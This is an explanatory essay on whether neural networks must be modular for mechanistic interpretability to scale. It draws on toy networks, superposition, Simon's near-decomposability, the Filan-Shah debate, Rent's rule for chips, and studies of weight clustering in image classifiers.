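# Whether modularity is a prerequisite for scaling mechanistic interpretability

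## What counts as a module, and what would it mean for interpretability to scale?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it. It examines the arithmetic between input and output, whereas ordinary testing compares only the inputs and outputs themselves. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats a common comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, in which every instruction can be inspected but none comes with an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis.

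On one view, mechanistic interpretability can succeed on a large network only if the network divides into modules that an analyst can understand one at a time and then put back together. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a module and what it means for interpretability to scale, and people use both terms loosely.

### A network with two jobs

A neural network is made of neurons arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the total is called its activation. Training sets the weights.

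Suppose a very small network converts units. It has two inputs, kilometres and kilograms, and two outputs, miles and pounds, with one layer of two neurons in between. A user fills in one input and leaves the other at zero. An engineer would probably wire it in the obvious way: one neuron copies the kilometres and feeds the miles output with a weight of 0.62, the other copies the kilograms and feeds the pounds output with a weight of 2.2, and all the cross-connections are zero. Call this the sorted converter. But the following wiring, the mixed converter, works just as well:

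h1 = km + kg
h2 = km − kg
miles = 0.31 × h1 + 0.31 × h2
pounds = 1.1 × h1 − 1.1 × h2

A query of 10 kilometres sets both neurons to 10, and the outputs are 6.2 miles and 0 pounds. A query of 10 kilograms sets the neurons to 10 and −10, and the outputs are 0 miles and 22 pounds. The two converters give the same outputs for every possible query, so no test of their inputs and outputs can tell them apart. All eight weights in the mixed converter are nonzero, so it is a dense network, the kind that ordinary training produces.

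The difference shows up under ablation, which means switching off part of a network, wholly or partly, to see whether its behaviour changes. If the kilogram neuron in the sorted converter is set to zero, the network stops converting kilograms but still converts kilometres correctly. Setting h2 to zero in the mixed converter breaks both conversions. Queries of 10 kilometres and 10 kilograms now give the same output, 3.1 miles and 11 pounds.

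A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. The mixed converter represents "this query is a distance" as the direction in which both neurons rise together, and "this query is a mass" as the direction in which one rises while the other falls. Neither neuron represents either property on its own. Researchers call neurons like these polysemantic because they respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues cite how common they are as a reason not to treat single neurons as the natural parts of a network. A circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out a given behaviour. In the mixed converter, the circuits for distances and masses share both neurons, but each uses a different four of the eight weights.

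Large language models have the same ingredients in a more elaborate arrangement, the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps for each token a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, a block of neurons that works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at one layer, leaving out a rescaling step, as

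new stream = old stream + attention(old stream) + MLP(old stream + attention(old stream))

After all the layers, the final stream is the starting vector plus the sum of everything the components have added. This lets the analyst ask how much any one component contributed. It does not by itself divide the network into parts, since each component works on a sum to which all the earlier ones have contributed. Barez and colleagues also point out that nothing in the arithmetic of the stream singles out its individual coordinates, so a feature may lie along any direction, as both features do in the mixed converter.

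### Three meanings of "modular"

A structural module is a group of units connected strongly to one another and weakly to the rest of the network. The sorted converter has two, while the mixed converter has none because each of its neurons connects as strongly to one job as to the other. Researchers can measure this kind of modularity from the wiring, without knowing what the network is for.

A functional module is a part that does one job and can be removed, or used alone, without disturbing the other jobs. In the mixed converter, no single neuron qualifies, but a direction does. If we subtract the two neurons' average from each of them, a query of 10 kilometres leaves both at zero, while a query of 10 kilograms still leaves them at 10 and −10. The network can no longer convert distances but still converts masses. Replacing both neurons' values with their average has the opposite effect.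 Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as the best evidence that two functions rely on separate machinery.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this into a graded test. They check whether two tasks dissociate when they remove sets of neurons, then whether they do so after a rotation of the activations, and then after a looser linear transformation that need not keep directions at right angles. One experiment used small recurrent networks (which carry a state from one moment to the next) trained on eleven tasks borrowed from cognitive science. The two tasks tested were responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with tanh neurons, removing neurons according to how specialised they looked gave a dissociation score of 0.00, and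 searching for a better choice of neurons raised it only to 0.08. The score was 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after the looser transformation. Networks with softplus neurons already scored 0.59 at the level of neurons. So the same two tasks can occupy separate neurons in one network and only separate directions in another. The method learns its transformation from labelled examples of the two tasks, so somebody has to know which tasks to look for, which is much harder with a language model than with eleven set tasks.

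A network can also have structural modules without clear functional ones. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a network from two densely wired groups of 25 neurons and showed each group its own handwritten digit. The correct answer was one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not, so in principle the groups needed to exchange only one bit. Even with only about one in nine of the possible links between the groups in place, each group specialised only weakly in its own digit. In an earlier version with groups of 100 neurons, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that two of their three measures of specialisation began to rise only when fewer than one link in a hundred remained. These are toy networks on a toy task, but they show that an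 analyst cannot infer what each group of neurons does from the wiring alone.

The last of the three meanings, sparse use, is that any one input needs only a small share of the network's parts, wherever those parts lie. It doesn't depend on how the parts are wired or whether they can be removed. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) contrasts structural modularity with "usage-based" modularity, which is closely related to sparse use. The mixed converter is a small example of sparse use. Its two jobs share every neuron, but they serve different queries, and each query needs only four of the eight weights. Half is not a small share, but a converter with a hundred jobs and a hundred neurons, mixed in the same way, would need only one per cent of its weights for any query and would still have no structural modules.

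Whether the mixed converter is sparse depends on what counts as a part. Every query changes both of its neurons, so it is sparse only when the parts are directions or circuits. An analyst has to find those before noticing that few of them are in use.

### Sharing more jobs than there are neurons

So far, the converter has had no more jobs than neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. For example, the converter could have a third job, litres to gallons, and still only two neurons. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, but they can be spaced evenly, 120 degrees apart. Each output then reads the strength of its own direction and treats any negative reading as zero. A query of 10 kilometres registers as 10 on its own direction and −5 on the other two, so the converter still returns 6.2 miles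 and nothing else. If the query combines 10 kilometres and 10 kilograms, they interfere with each other and both answers are half what they should be. Adding 10 litres makes all three cancel completely.

The arrangement works only because queries come one at a time. It also spoils the clean removal that was possible with two jobs. Delete the distance direction and a query of 10 kilograms now gives 16.5 pounds where it used to give 22. This converter has sparse use, no structural modules, and no functional modules in the strict sense either. It is a small case of entangled computation, in which the parts doing different jobs share weights or interact so much that they cannot be studied separately. (In a deeper network, where mixed neurons feed further mixed neurons, the jobs would share weights as well.)

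*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the general condition for superposition: far fewer features are active at any moment than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features. The network gains variety, since a thousand features with at most three active at once allow about 167 million combinations. It is less certain how much superposition occurs in real language models. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

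Whole computations can overlap too. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored many models in a single set of parameters (a network's adjustable numbers, mostly weights) and retrieved them individually. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) argues that circuits in real networks are unlikely to be neatly separated, and introduces the term "circuit superposition" for subnetworks that share parameters.

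The number of circuits that can share a network's neurons depends on how few are active at once. *Circuits in Superposition*, a research post from the group Apollo Research, sketched a way of packing many small networks into one large one. *Circuits in Superposition 2* revised the method because the original estimate of how errors build up over several layers was wrong. Under the revised method, a network with D neurons per layer can hold roughly D²/(z²d²) circuits of width d, where z is the number of circuits active at once. If D is 10,000 and d is 10, a network that gives every circuit its own neurons has room for 1,000 circuits. Ignoring constants and logarithms, sharing neurons makes room for about 10,000 circuits if ten are active at once, but only about 100 if a hundred are, which is worse than keeping them separate. These figures describe what is possible, and according to the first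 post, real networks probably do not work in exactly this way.

Some networks are designed for sparse use. In a mixture of experts, many layers each contain small subnetworks, called experts, and a routing function picks a few of them for each token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this as the main way production systems add capacity without a proportional increase in computation. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them per token, about 3 per cent. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 552 billion parameters in its main network and activates 8 billion per token while reading a prompt and 16 billion while writing the answer.

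Sparse activation seems able to encourage functional modules without guaranteeing that each expert is one. In the first several layers of *DeepSeek-V4*, a fixed hash function of the token's ID determines the expert, so the tokens that one expert handles may have nothing in common. Where routing is learned, the evidence is more mixed. *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that the features most closely aligned with a single expert often span unrelated concepts, while *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that one neuron inside an expert is often enough to detect a concept that dense models spread over many neurons. These findings are compatible, since an expert may do several unrelated jobs and still use a single neuron for each. Rossigneux and Haroun trained image classifiers to keep only one group of neurons active in a layer, and found that pictures from the same broad category went to the same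 group about three times as often as chance would predict.

### What scaling demands

"Interpretability scales" can mean at least three things, and a method may deliver one without the others.

In the weakest sense, an interpretability method scales if it runs on larger models. Sparse autoencoders met this standard by mid-2024, when researchers applied them to models with billions of parameters. They represent a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. But Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted features may play no causal role.

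For interpretability to scale, the resources a method needs, in computing and researchers' time, must also grow no faster than the model. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two models, the larger with between five and six times the parameters of the smaller. A method that meets this requirement would need at most that many times the resources for the larger model, while one whose needs grew with the square of model size would need over thirty times as much. Barez and colleagues give two reasons why mechanistic analysis tends not to meet the requirement. The relevant computation may be spread over many components, and complex behaviour unfolds over long stretches of text, whereas most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token.

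The method should also maintain its coverage, the share of a model's behaviour it explains, as models grow. If it accounts for 60 per cent of what a small model does, it should account for 60 per cent of what a large one does. Without this requirement, a researcher could easily meet the other two by explaining the same ten behaviours in every model, with the same effort each time, while the unexplained remainder grew.

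Coverage is also the hardest of the three to measure. Under a common test, a circuit succeeds if it reproduces the model's performance on a chosen set of queries, and the choice of queries can make the explanation look better than it is. Someone who tested the mixed converter only on distances could conclude that both neurons simply hold the number of kilometres, and every test result would fit that conclusion. A faithful explanation is the goal, and it must match what the network computes, not only its output on the inputs examined. Sharkey and colleagues set roughly this standard when they count successful prediction, even on arbitrary inputs, as a mark of understanding.

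### The question in two forms

The claim that modularity is a prerequisite can be stated in a strong or a weak form. In the strong form, no method can meet all three demands on large networks unless those networks have structural modules. In the weak form, no method can meet them unless the networks have sparse use. The two forms differ on networks built like the hundred-job mixed converter. The strong form implies that such networks cannot be explained as they grow, while the weak form allows that they can be, provided that someone can find the directions.

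Despite their names, neither the strong form nor the weak form implies the other. Béna and Goodman's two-group network, for example, has structural modules, but both work on every input. The strong form is strong in a practical sense, because it requires something of the wiring itself, while the weak form concerns only how much of the network each input needs. Functional modules are closer to what the analyst wants, since a part that does one job can be described. The analyst can look for them among structural modules or among directions in a dense network.

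Both forms state only a necessary condition, so researchers could still fail to interpret a network that satisfies either one. The argument for either condition rests on how quickly the number of possible interactions between parts increases as a network grows.

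## Why might understanding a large network depend on modules?

The case for modules begins with the limits of whoever does the analysing. It has four premises:

1. An analyst can hold only a few things in mind at once.
2. The analyst therefore has to explain the whole network through its parts.
3. The analyst can explain the parts separately only if their interactions are few or easy to summarise.
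4. The number of parts grows with the model.

Analysts can therefore keep up with growing models only if the models divide into parts whose interactions stay few or easy to summarise at every size. The premise about growth is arithmetic, and the one about memory is hard to dispute as long as the analysts are people (machines may have other limits). The argument depends mostly on the two premises between them.

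The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because the premises don't require the parts to be groups of neurons. The parts could be directions like those in the mixed converter, provided that the directions interacted little. The strong form of the claim needs the further assumption that only separation in the wiring can keep interactions low, and the premises give no reason to believe that.

### Rooms, cubicles and watches

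The reasoning goes back to Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which describes a hypothetical building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

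If we tabulate the rate at which heat flows between every two cubicles, the large numbers fall into blocks, one for each room, and every number outside the blocks is zero or very small. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. He concluded that each room behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and that over a long time it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. The thermometer reading summarises a room's interaction with its neighbours, since someone studying the room next door can use that one number in place of the temperatures of a dozen cubicles.

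Nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, yet Simon found them throughout nature. He explained why with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by the telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then groups of ten groups, so he loses only a few parts at each interruption. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus finishes 44 of every million watches he starts and takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to complete one. Simon concluded that most of the complex systems we see are hierarchies because hierarchies had time to evolve.

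Not much of this carries over directly to neural networks. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts all the weights together in small steps and loses no progress when interrupted, so the parable gives no reason to expect sub-assemblies in a trained network. The result about heat concerns a system that settles down over time, whereas a transformer processes each token in one pass through its layers. The idea that an analyst might replace everything outside a part with a few numbers does carry over. Simon also made an exception that fits transformers rather well. Consumption is linked strongly to most other sectors of an economy, so an economy counts as nearly decomposable only if the analyst gives consumption a special place. The residual stream, which every layer shares, would need the same treatment.

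Simon wrote that complex systems without a hierarchy may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because working out their behaviour would exceed human powers of memory and computation. This weakens the argument that understanding a large network depends on modules because many sciences have succeeded by taking things apart. If people tend not to notice systems that resist being taken apart, those sciences are a biased sample.

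### How separate do the parts have to be?

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson studied how life scientists find mechanisms and distinguished two steps. Decomposition means identifying a system's component tasks and structures, and localization means assigning particular tasks to particular structures. An analyst can identify the tasks correctly and still fail to localize them. For the mixed converter, "converts distances" and "converts masses" is a correct list of tasks, but neither task can be assigned to a particular neuron. Bechtel and Richardson regard both steps as useful but fallible because they assume that nature comes in separable pieces, which is sometimes false.

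The separation between modules doesn't have to be very clean, at least in a small system. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, gives the example of the macaque's visual system, where neuroscientists have identified 32 regions and about 300 sets of connections, roughly a third of those possible. The regions influence one another heavily, mostly in both directions, but some process colour and others shape or movement. Bechtel requires only that components be independent enough for an investigator to say what each one does, and accepts that other components modulate it. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, doesn't require clean separation either. It defends studying the parts of a pathway in isolation, and argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to look for there.

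Others doubt that every system has modules to separate. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, hold that reverse engineering in general assumes near-decomposability, but they allow that some mechanisms have no middle level. For example, a regular network of simple nodes has no level between the individual nodes and the behaviour of the whole. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, go further, arguing that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localization. In their view, philosophers must either broaden the definition of mechanistic explanation to cover these cases or accept them as counterexamples.

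This objection to the second premise has limited force here, because the premise is true almost by definition for mechanistic interpretability. If Silberstein and Chemero are right, there may be other kinds of understanding worth having, and these might still be possible for a network without usable parts.

Bechtel's example raises a problem of scale, however. An investigator can cope with a third of all possible connections among 32 regions, but a third of the possible connections among a million parts would be more than 10^11.

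### Counting the checks

If an analyst has to check every pair of parts in a network for an interaction, a network with n parts requires n(n − 1)/2 checks. A million parts would require about 5 × 10^11 checks, which would take nearly 16,000 years at one check per second.

Now suppose the parts fall into 1,000 modules of 1,000 parts each, and parts in different modules do not interact except through a summary. Each module contains about 500,000 pairs, so the checks inside modules come to about 5 × 10^8, or 16 years' work. The analyst also has to check how the modules fit together, but there are only about 500,000 pairs of modules, which adds less than a week. (This assumes one check per pair of modules, which is where the summaries come in.)

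Dividing a network of n parts into modules of m parts reduces the number of pairs to check from about n²/2 to about nm/2. If m stays the same as the network grows, doubling the network doubles the work, whereas checking every pair would quadruple it. This meets the requirement that the work of interpreting a model grow no faster than the model.

Modules reduce the number of checks far less if even a few of the pairs that cross module boundaries also matter. If 1 per cent of them do, they add about 5 × 10^9 checks, ten times as many as all the modules contain. The total is then 5.5 × 10^9, or about 174 years, and the reduction falls from a thousandfold to about ninetyfold. The added checks outnumber those within modules by even more in larger networks, because the number of crossing pairs grows with the square of n. With a billion parts and modules of the same size, the modules contain 5 ×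 10^11 pairs, while 1 per cent of the crossing pairs is about 5 × 10^15, ten thousand times as many. If 1 per cent of crossing pairs matter, modules can never reduce the number of checks by more than a factor of 100, however large the network.

The share of pairs of parts in different modules that matter has to fall as the network grows. For those pairs to take no more work to understand than the modules themselves, the share can be about one in a thousand when there are a million parts, but only one in a million when there are a billion.

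Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the analyst knows which crossing pairs matter. Without an efficient way to find them, the analyst would have to check every pair. Weak interactions between modules may also add up. For any part in the example, there are about a thousand times as many parts outside its module as inside. If each outside part has a thousandth of the influence of an inside part, and all the influences push in the same direction, the outside parts together matter as much as the inside parts. If the influences mostly cancel, their combined effect would be much smaller.

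Modules of 1,000 parts are still far too large for an analyst who can hold only a few things in mind. Such an analyst needs modules within modules, like those in Hora's watches. If the million parts form groups of ten, those groups form larger groups of ten, and so on up to the whole network, there are 111,111 groups across six levels, each with 45 pairs to check. The whole network then takes about 5 × 10^6 checks, or 58 days, and the analyst never has to think about more than ten things at once.

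### Why few connections are not enough

The third premise is that interactions must be either few or easy to summarise. A network's interactions can be few but hard to summarise.

If a million parts are connected at random, with ten two-way connections each, the network has 5 million connections. Inspecting them all takes 58 days, the same as for the nested groups of ten. But almost certainly, every way of dividing this network into equal halves severs more than a million connections.

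The difficulty comes when the analyst asks what could have influenced a particular part. One step away there are ten parts, each with nine further connections. Within two steps there are about 100 parts, and within four about 8,000. Within six there would be 664,000 if no two paths met, but many do, so the true figure is about half the network. A seventh step takes in nearly all the rest. Even after inspecting every connection and learning exactly what each one does, the analyst cannot explain the state of one part without considering most of the others.

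In a network with good modules, the analyst can stop the same trace at the edge of a module, on reaching a signal with a known meaning, such as "this word is a verb". Answering the question at hand doesn't require knowing how the neighbouring module worked that out. Sparse connections make a network easier to inspect, and modules add the summaries that allow a trace to stop early.

A trace can also stay short without any cuts if only two of each part's connections matter on a given input, since six steps back then involve at most 126 parts. This is sparse use, the condition in the weak form of the claim. But it helps with only one input at a time, because the next input may involve a different 126 parts. To make general claims about the network's behaviour, the analyst still needs descriptions that hold across inputs.

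### The exchange between Filan and Shah

Daniel Filan, then a doctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, applied this way of thinking to neural networks in a June 2018 blog post, *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*. Filan wanted tools that would turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an outline of a program for human readers. The outline could contain large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", as long as the tools could keep breaking each step down until someone could understand each piece with pen and paper within an hour. Substituting the pieces back into the outline should reproduce the original network exactly or very closely.

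Filan also insisted that the steps be meaningful. Describing a 256-layer image classifier as two functions, its first 128 layers followed by its last 128, is accurate but useless. A useful description would mention edge detectors and how the network combines them to find floppy ears.

In reply, Wei Dai, a programmer, described once rewriting a piece of compression software from scratch because a bug in someone else's code was too hard to find. The new version was easier to follow but significantly slower. Dai expected that a highly capable network trained only for performance would have so many modules, with so many interactions between them, that no team could understand it.

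Filan hoped to prevent this by adding a simple term to the training objective to make networks easier to understand. Dai wondered about training modules separately. Filan doubted that this would work, because small modules with concrete tasks would be hard to combine and their errors might cascade, while a few large modules would themselves be hard to interpret.

In 2020 Filan suggested that developers could use such understanding to check, before releasing a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, thought that work on analysing networks was valuable but did not expect it to prevent catastrophes in this way, mainly because of the cost.

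Shah wrote that in the best case, where networks are "nice and modular", the difficulty of understanding them would grow linearly with their complexity, and the effort of understanding them could remain a constant multiple of the effort of building them. Shah thought it more likely that the difficulty would grow faster than linearly, since people may not easily recognise modules even where they exist. Understanding would then take a growing share of the total effort. Filan basically agreed and gave this as the reason for working on modularity, which included measuring how far trained networks cluster.

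They agreed on how modules would affect the growth in cost, but a constant multiple may still be very large. Shah suggested that even if the research on modularity went perfectly, a network that its developers understood might cost 100 times as much as one they didn't, which seemed prohibitive. Shah later admitted to making up the figure of 100 and offered a rough estimate based on existing work. Training an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost about $50. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years understanding one such classifier, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training.

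Shah listed some reasons why the true ratio might be lower. Including researchers' time in the cost of training might halve the ratio, including the trial runs that developers use to choose settings might halve it again, and including the cost of collecting data might reduce it by a factor of ten. Together, these corrections would lower the ratio from 50,000 to 1,250. At that ratio, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $125 billion to understand.

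Filan thought that any estimate based on this work would be too high, because later projects would start from what the researchers had learned about what to look for. That seems fair, since the ten person-years went partly into inventing the methods. One small image classifier is also a poor guide to the effort other networks would take. The estimate is better evidence of the state of the field in 2020 than of how much work understanding a network must take.

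Filan also questioned the comparison because the compute needed for training grows faster than the size of the model. Early studies of language models found that error falls roughly as the 0.05 power of compute and as the 0.08 power of the number of parameters. Setting the two equal implies that compute grows as the 1.6 power of model size. Filan was unsure that this step was legitimate, but Shah thought the result reasonable. If it holds, and the effort of understanding grows only linearly, a model with 1,000 times as many parameters takes about 63,000 times as much compute to train and 1,000 times as much effort to understand. The ratio of 1,250 would then fall to about 20. The effort of checking all pairs would still grow faster than training compute, because it grows as the square of model size.

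The two also disagreed about how far anyone can trust a summary, though neither had experimental evidence. Shah argued that all abstractions are leaky, meaning that the details they hide sometimes matter, so an analyst who stacks one abstraction on another may miss problems. Programmers presumably understand the code they write, and it still has bugs. Filan answered that once analysts have a description of a module under which everything would be fine, they can train the module to fit the description more closely. If they retrain each module independently, the remaining errors should be unrelated and make performance somewhat worse rather than cause a catastrophe. Shah replied that abstractions probably leak because no good leak-free ones exist, in which case the retraining wouldn't work very well.

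Shah raised another difficulty, which modules do not remove. People understood image classifiers partly because they already had words for what the classifiers detect. More capable systems may use concepts that people don't have yet, especially in fields such as protein folding, where human intuition is weak. Filan saw no way to avoid the extra work this would take, but thought that specialists would usually know what the inputs meant. They could interpret the modules nearest the input, use those to interpret the next ones, and so on through the network.

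Shah began by admitting to not understanding how a laptop works at a mechanistic level, despite long training in computer science and the fact that people design laptops to be understood. Filan answered that only the developers need to understand a system, and that they can divide the work. Someone has to understand the gates, but no single person has to understand all of them, or even all the larger subsystems. Shah agreed to drop the laptop example.

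Another commenter then observed that laptops did not fall out of the sky, since engineers had built up their understanding over years of development. Shah used the phrase to distinguish two projects. In the first, developers build small modules, understand them, and use them to build larger ones. They would understand the result much as a manufacturer understands a laptop, but Shah thought they would fall behind competitors who trained the whole system at once. In the second, which Shah took to be Filan's, developers train the whole network with some encouragement towards modularity and then try to understand it, as they would a laptop that "fell out of the sky". Shah also suggested a compromise, in which developers train a moderately capable network as a whole, study its modules, and reuse them in training a more capable one.

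Someone who builds a system from modules knows in advance how to summarize each module, but someone who receives the finished system has to discover those summaries, which may take a lot of work.

### Chips as a favourable case

Some engineers have to work out what a chip does without its original design. Digital design typically starts from a description of registers, which hold numbers, and of the signals that flow between them. Software translates this into a list of logic gates and the wires that join them. An engineer who has only the list starts by grouping the gates. Gates that treat neighbouring bits in the same way probably handle a single number, and a group that always outputs the sum of its two inputs is an adder, however its gates are arranged. Automatic grouping has a long history. The Kernighan–Lin algorithm, for instance, splits a circuit into two halves and swaps pairs of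 gates between them to reduce the number of wires that cross.

Such methods have something to find because relatively few wires leave a typical block of gates. E. F. Rent, an engineer at IBM, described the regularity in two internal memoranda in 1960. Lanzerotti, Fiorenza and Rand (2005), in *Microminiature packaging and integrated circuitry*, published the memoranda and reviewed the work that grew out of them. Rent's rule, in the form that engineers now use, is

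terminals = t × g^p

Here g is the number of gates in a block, and the terminals are the points where wires enter or leave it. The coefficient t is roughly the number of terminals for a single gate, and p is the Rent exponent. Doubling a block's terminals takes twice as many gates if p is 1, and four times as many if p is 0.5.

Lanzerotti and colleagues list values from 1990 for several kinds of chip, which give the following numbers of terminals:

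| Type of chip | t | p | Terminals for 1,000 gates | Terminals for 1,000,000 gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static memory | 6 | 0.12 | 14 | 31 |
| Microprocessors | 0.82 | 0.45 | 18 | 411 |
| Gate arrays | 1.9 | 0.50 | 60 | 1,900 |

In the random network with ten connections per part, a connected group of 1,000 parts has about 8,000 outside connections. Under the rule, a microprocessor block of 1,000 gates has 18. A block of a million gates is 1,000 times larger but has only about 22 times as many outside connections. The share of interactions that cross the boundary therefore falls with size, as the cost calculation required.

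The rule is an empirical tendency that not every circuit follows neatly. Across the designs Lanzerotti and colleagues list, the exponent p ranges from 0.12 to 0.99, partly because engineers measure it in different ways. Some compare the pins and gates of whole chips, and others cut a design into successively smaller pieces. Course notes from the University of Cambridge give an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7 for most general subsystems. At the extremes, it is 0 for a shift register, a chain of cells that pass bits along, and 1 for a circuit with no local wiring. A low exponent also limits only the number of signals an analyst has to describe, not their complexity, since a single wire can carry a long and complicated message.

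Chips are well suited to being understood part by part, but it would be rash to assume that neural networks are too. Designers assemble a chip from modules with standard jobs, so an engineer knows what an adder is before finding one. Wires take up space and consume power, which gives designers a reason to keep connections local. *Machine-Likeness and Explanation by Decomposition* argues more generally that machine-like systems are especially open to this kind of explanation. Such structure may not require a designer, since neuroscientists have found that Rent's rule also holds among the regions of a fruit fly's brain. But brains also have a reason to keep connections local, because they have to grow and supply their wiring.

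Ordinary training does not penalize connections between neurons in neighbouring layers, and it does not provide a set of standard components. In a dense network, the number of connections leaving a group of neurons in one layer grows in proportion to the size of the group, which corresponds to a Rent exponent of 1. Counting connections therefore cannot reveal modules in such a network. Any modules it has must show up in the strengths of the weights or in what the neurons do.

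## Do ordinary trained networks contain separable modules?

Researchers first looked for structural modules in the strengths of the weights, which they can examine without running the network. They treat the network as a graph with a node for each neuron and a link for each weight. The strength of a link is the absolute value of its weight, and a neuron's degree is the total strength of its links. The researchers then divide the neurons into clusters and score the division.

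### Two scores for a division

One score is the normalised cut, or n-cut. For each cluster, we divide the weight of the links that leave it by its total degree, and then add up the results:

n-cut = sum over clusters of (weight leaving ÷ cluster's degree)

A low n-cut means that the clusters are well separated. The other common score is Q, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced for networks of all kinds. It compares the share of weight inside the clusters with the share we would expect if the links fell at random and every neuron kept its degree:

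Q = sum over clusters of [weight inside ÷ total weight − (cluster's degree ÷ total degree)²]

Suppose a network is divided into two halves and its links have a total weight of 20, with 9 inside each half and 2 between them. Each half has a degree of 20, because links inside it count twice and links between the halves count once. The n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. Links inside the halves hold 90 per cent of the weight, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, so Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the weight is instead 5 inside each half and 10 between them, the n-cut rises to 1 and Q falls to 0, which means the division is no better than chance.

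The sorted converter has an n-cut of 0 when we divide it into clusters by job. Every division of the mixed converter into two clusters has an n-cut of at least 1.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's weight that leaves it, which is 10 per cent in the first example and 50 per cent in the second. At 50 per cent, if every unit of weight took the same effort to check, the links between equal clusters would take as much work as the links inside them.

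Trying every possible division would take far too long, so researchers use an approximation called spectral clustering. They compute the graph's normalised Laplacian matrix and find the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, one for each cluster they want. These eigenvectors give every neuron a set of coordinates, which tend to be similar for strongly linked neurons. A standard clustering algorithm then groups neurons with nearby coordinates.

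### Clusters in image classifiers

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues applied this method mainly to image classifiers, usually with 12 clusters. Any uneven set of weights will cluster to some degree, so as a baseline they randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the result, repeating this 50 times for each network (100 times for the largest ones). If a trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, some of its clustering comes from how training arranged the weights.

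The smallest networks were MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The researchers used pruning on some of them, which set 90% of the weights to zero, or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The larger networks included several that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. The last two columns of the table show the share of weight that leaves a cluster.

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut when shuffled | Share leaving | Share leaving when shuffled |
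|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% | 85% |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% | 77% |
| The same, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% | 77% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% | 24% |

All these networks cluster better than at least 99 per cent of their shuffled versions, but the margins are small. In the pruned MLP without dropout, the links between clusters carry nearly three times as much weight as the links inside them. ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 cluster much better, but their shuffled versions do almost as well, so most of their clustering must come from the architecture and the spread of weight sizes, and little from what the networks learned. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020),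 called its trained MLPs "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

None of the 40 small convolutional networks that Filan and colleagues pruned was more clustered than all its shuffled versions, and the same was true of 24 of 25 unpruned VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Pruned MLPs trained on digits with a penalty on the total size of the weights were far less clustered than their shuffled versions, with an average n-cut of 10.06 against 2.72.

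The result also depends on the number of clusters. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, most of the pruned MLPs were more clusterable than every shuffled version, but with two clusters none were. This is probably because neurons connect only to neighbouring layers, so splitting any such network into early and late layers cuts relatively few connections, whatever the network has learned. Filan had earlier dismissed this kind of division as accurate but useless.

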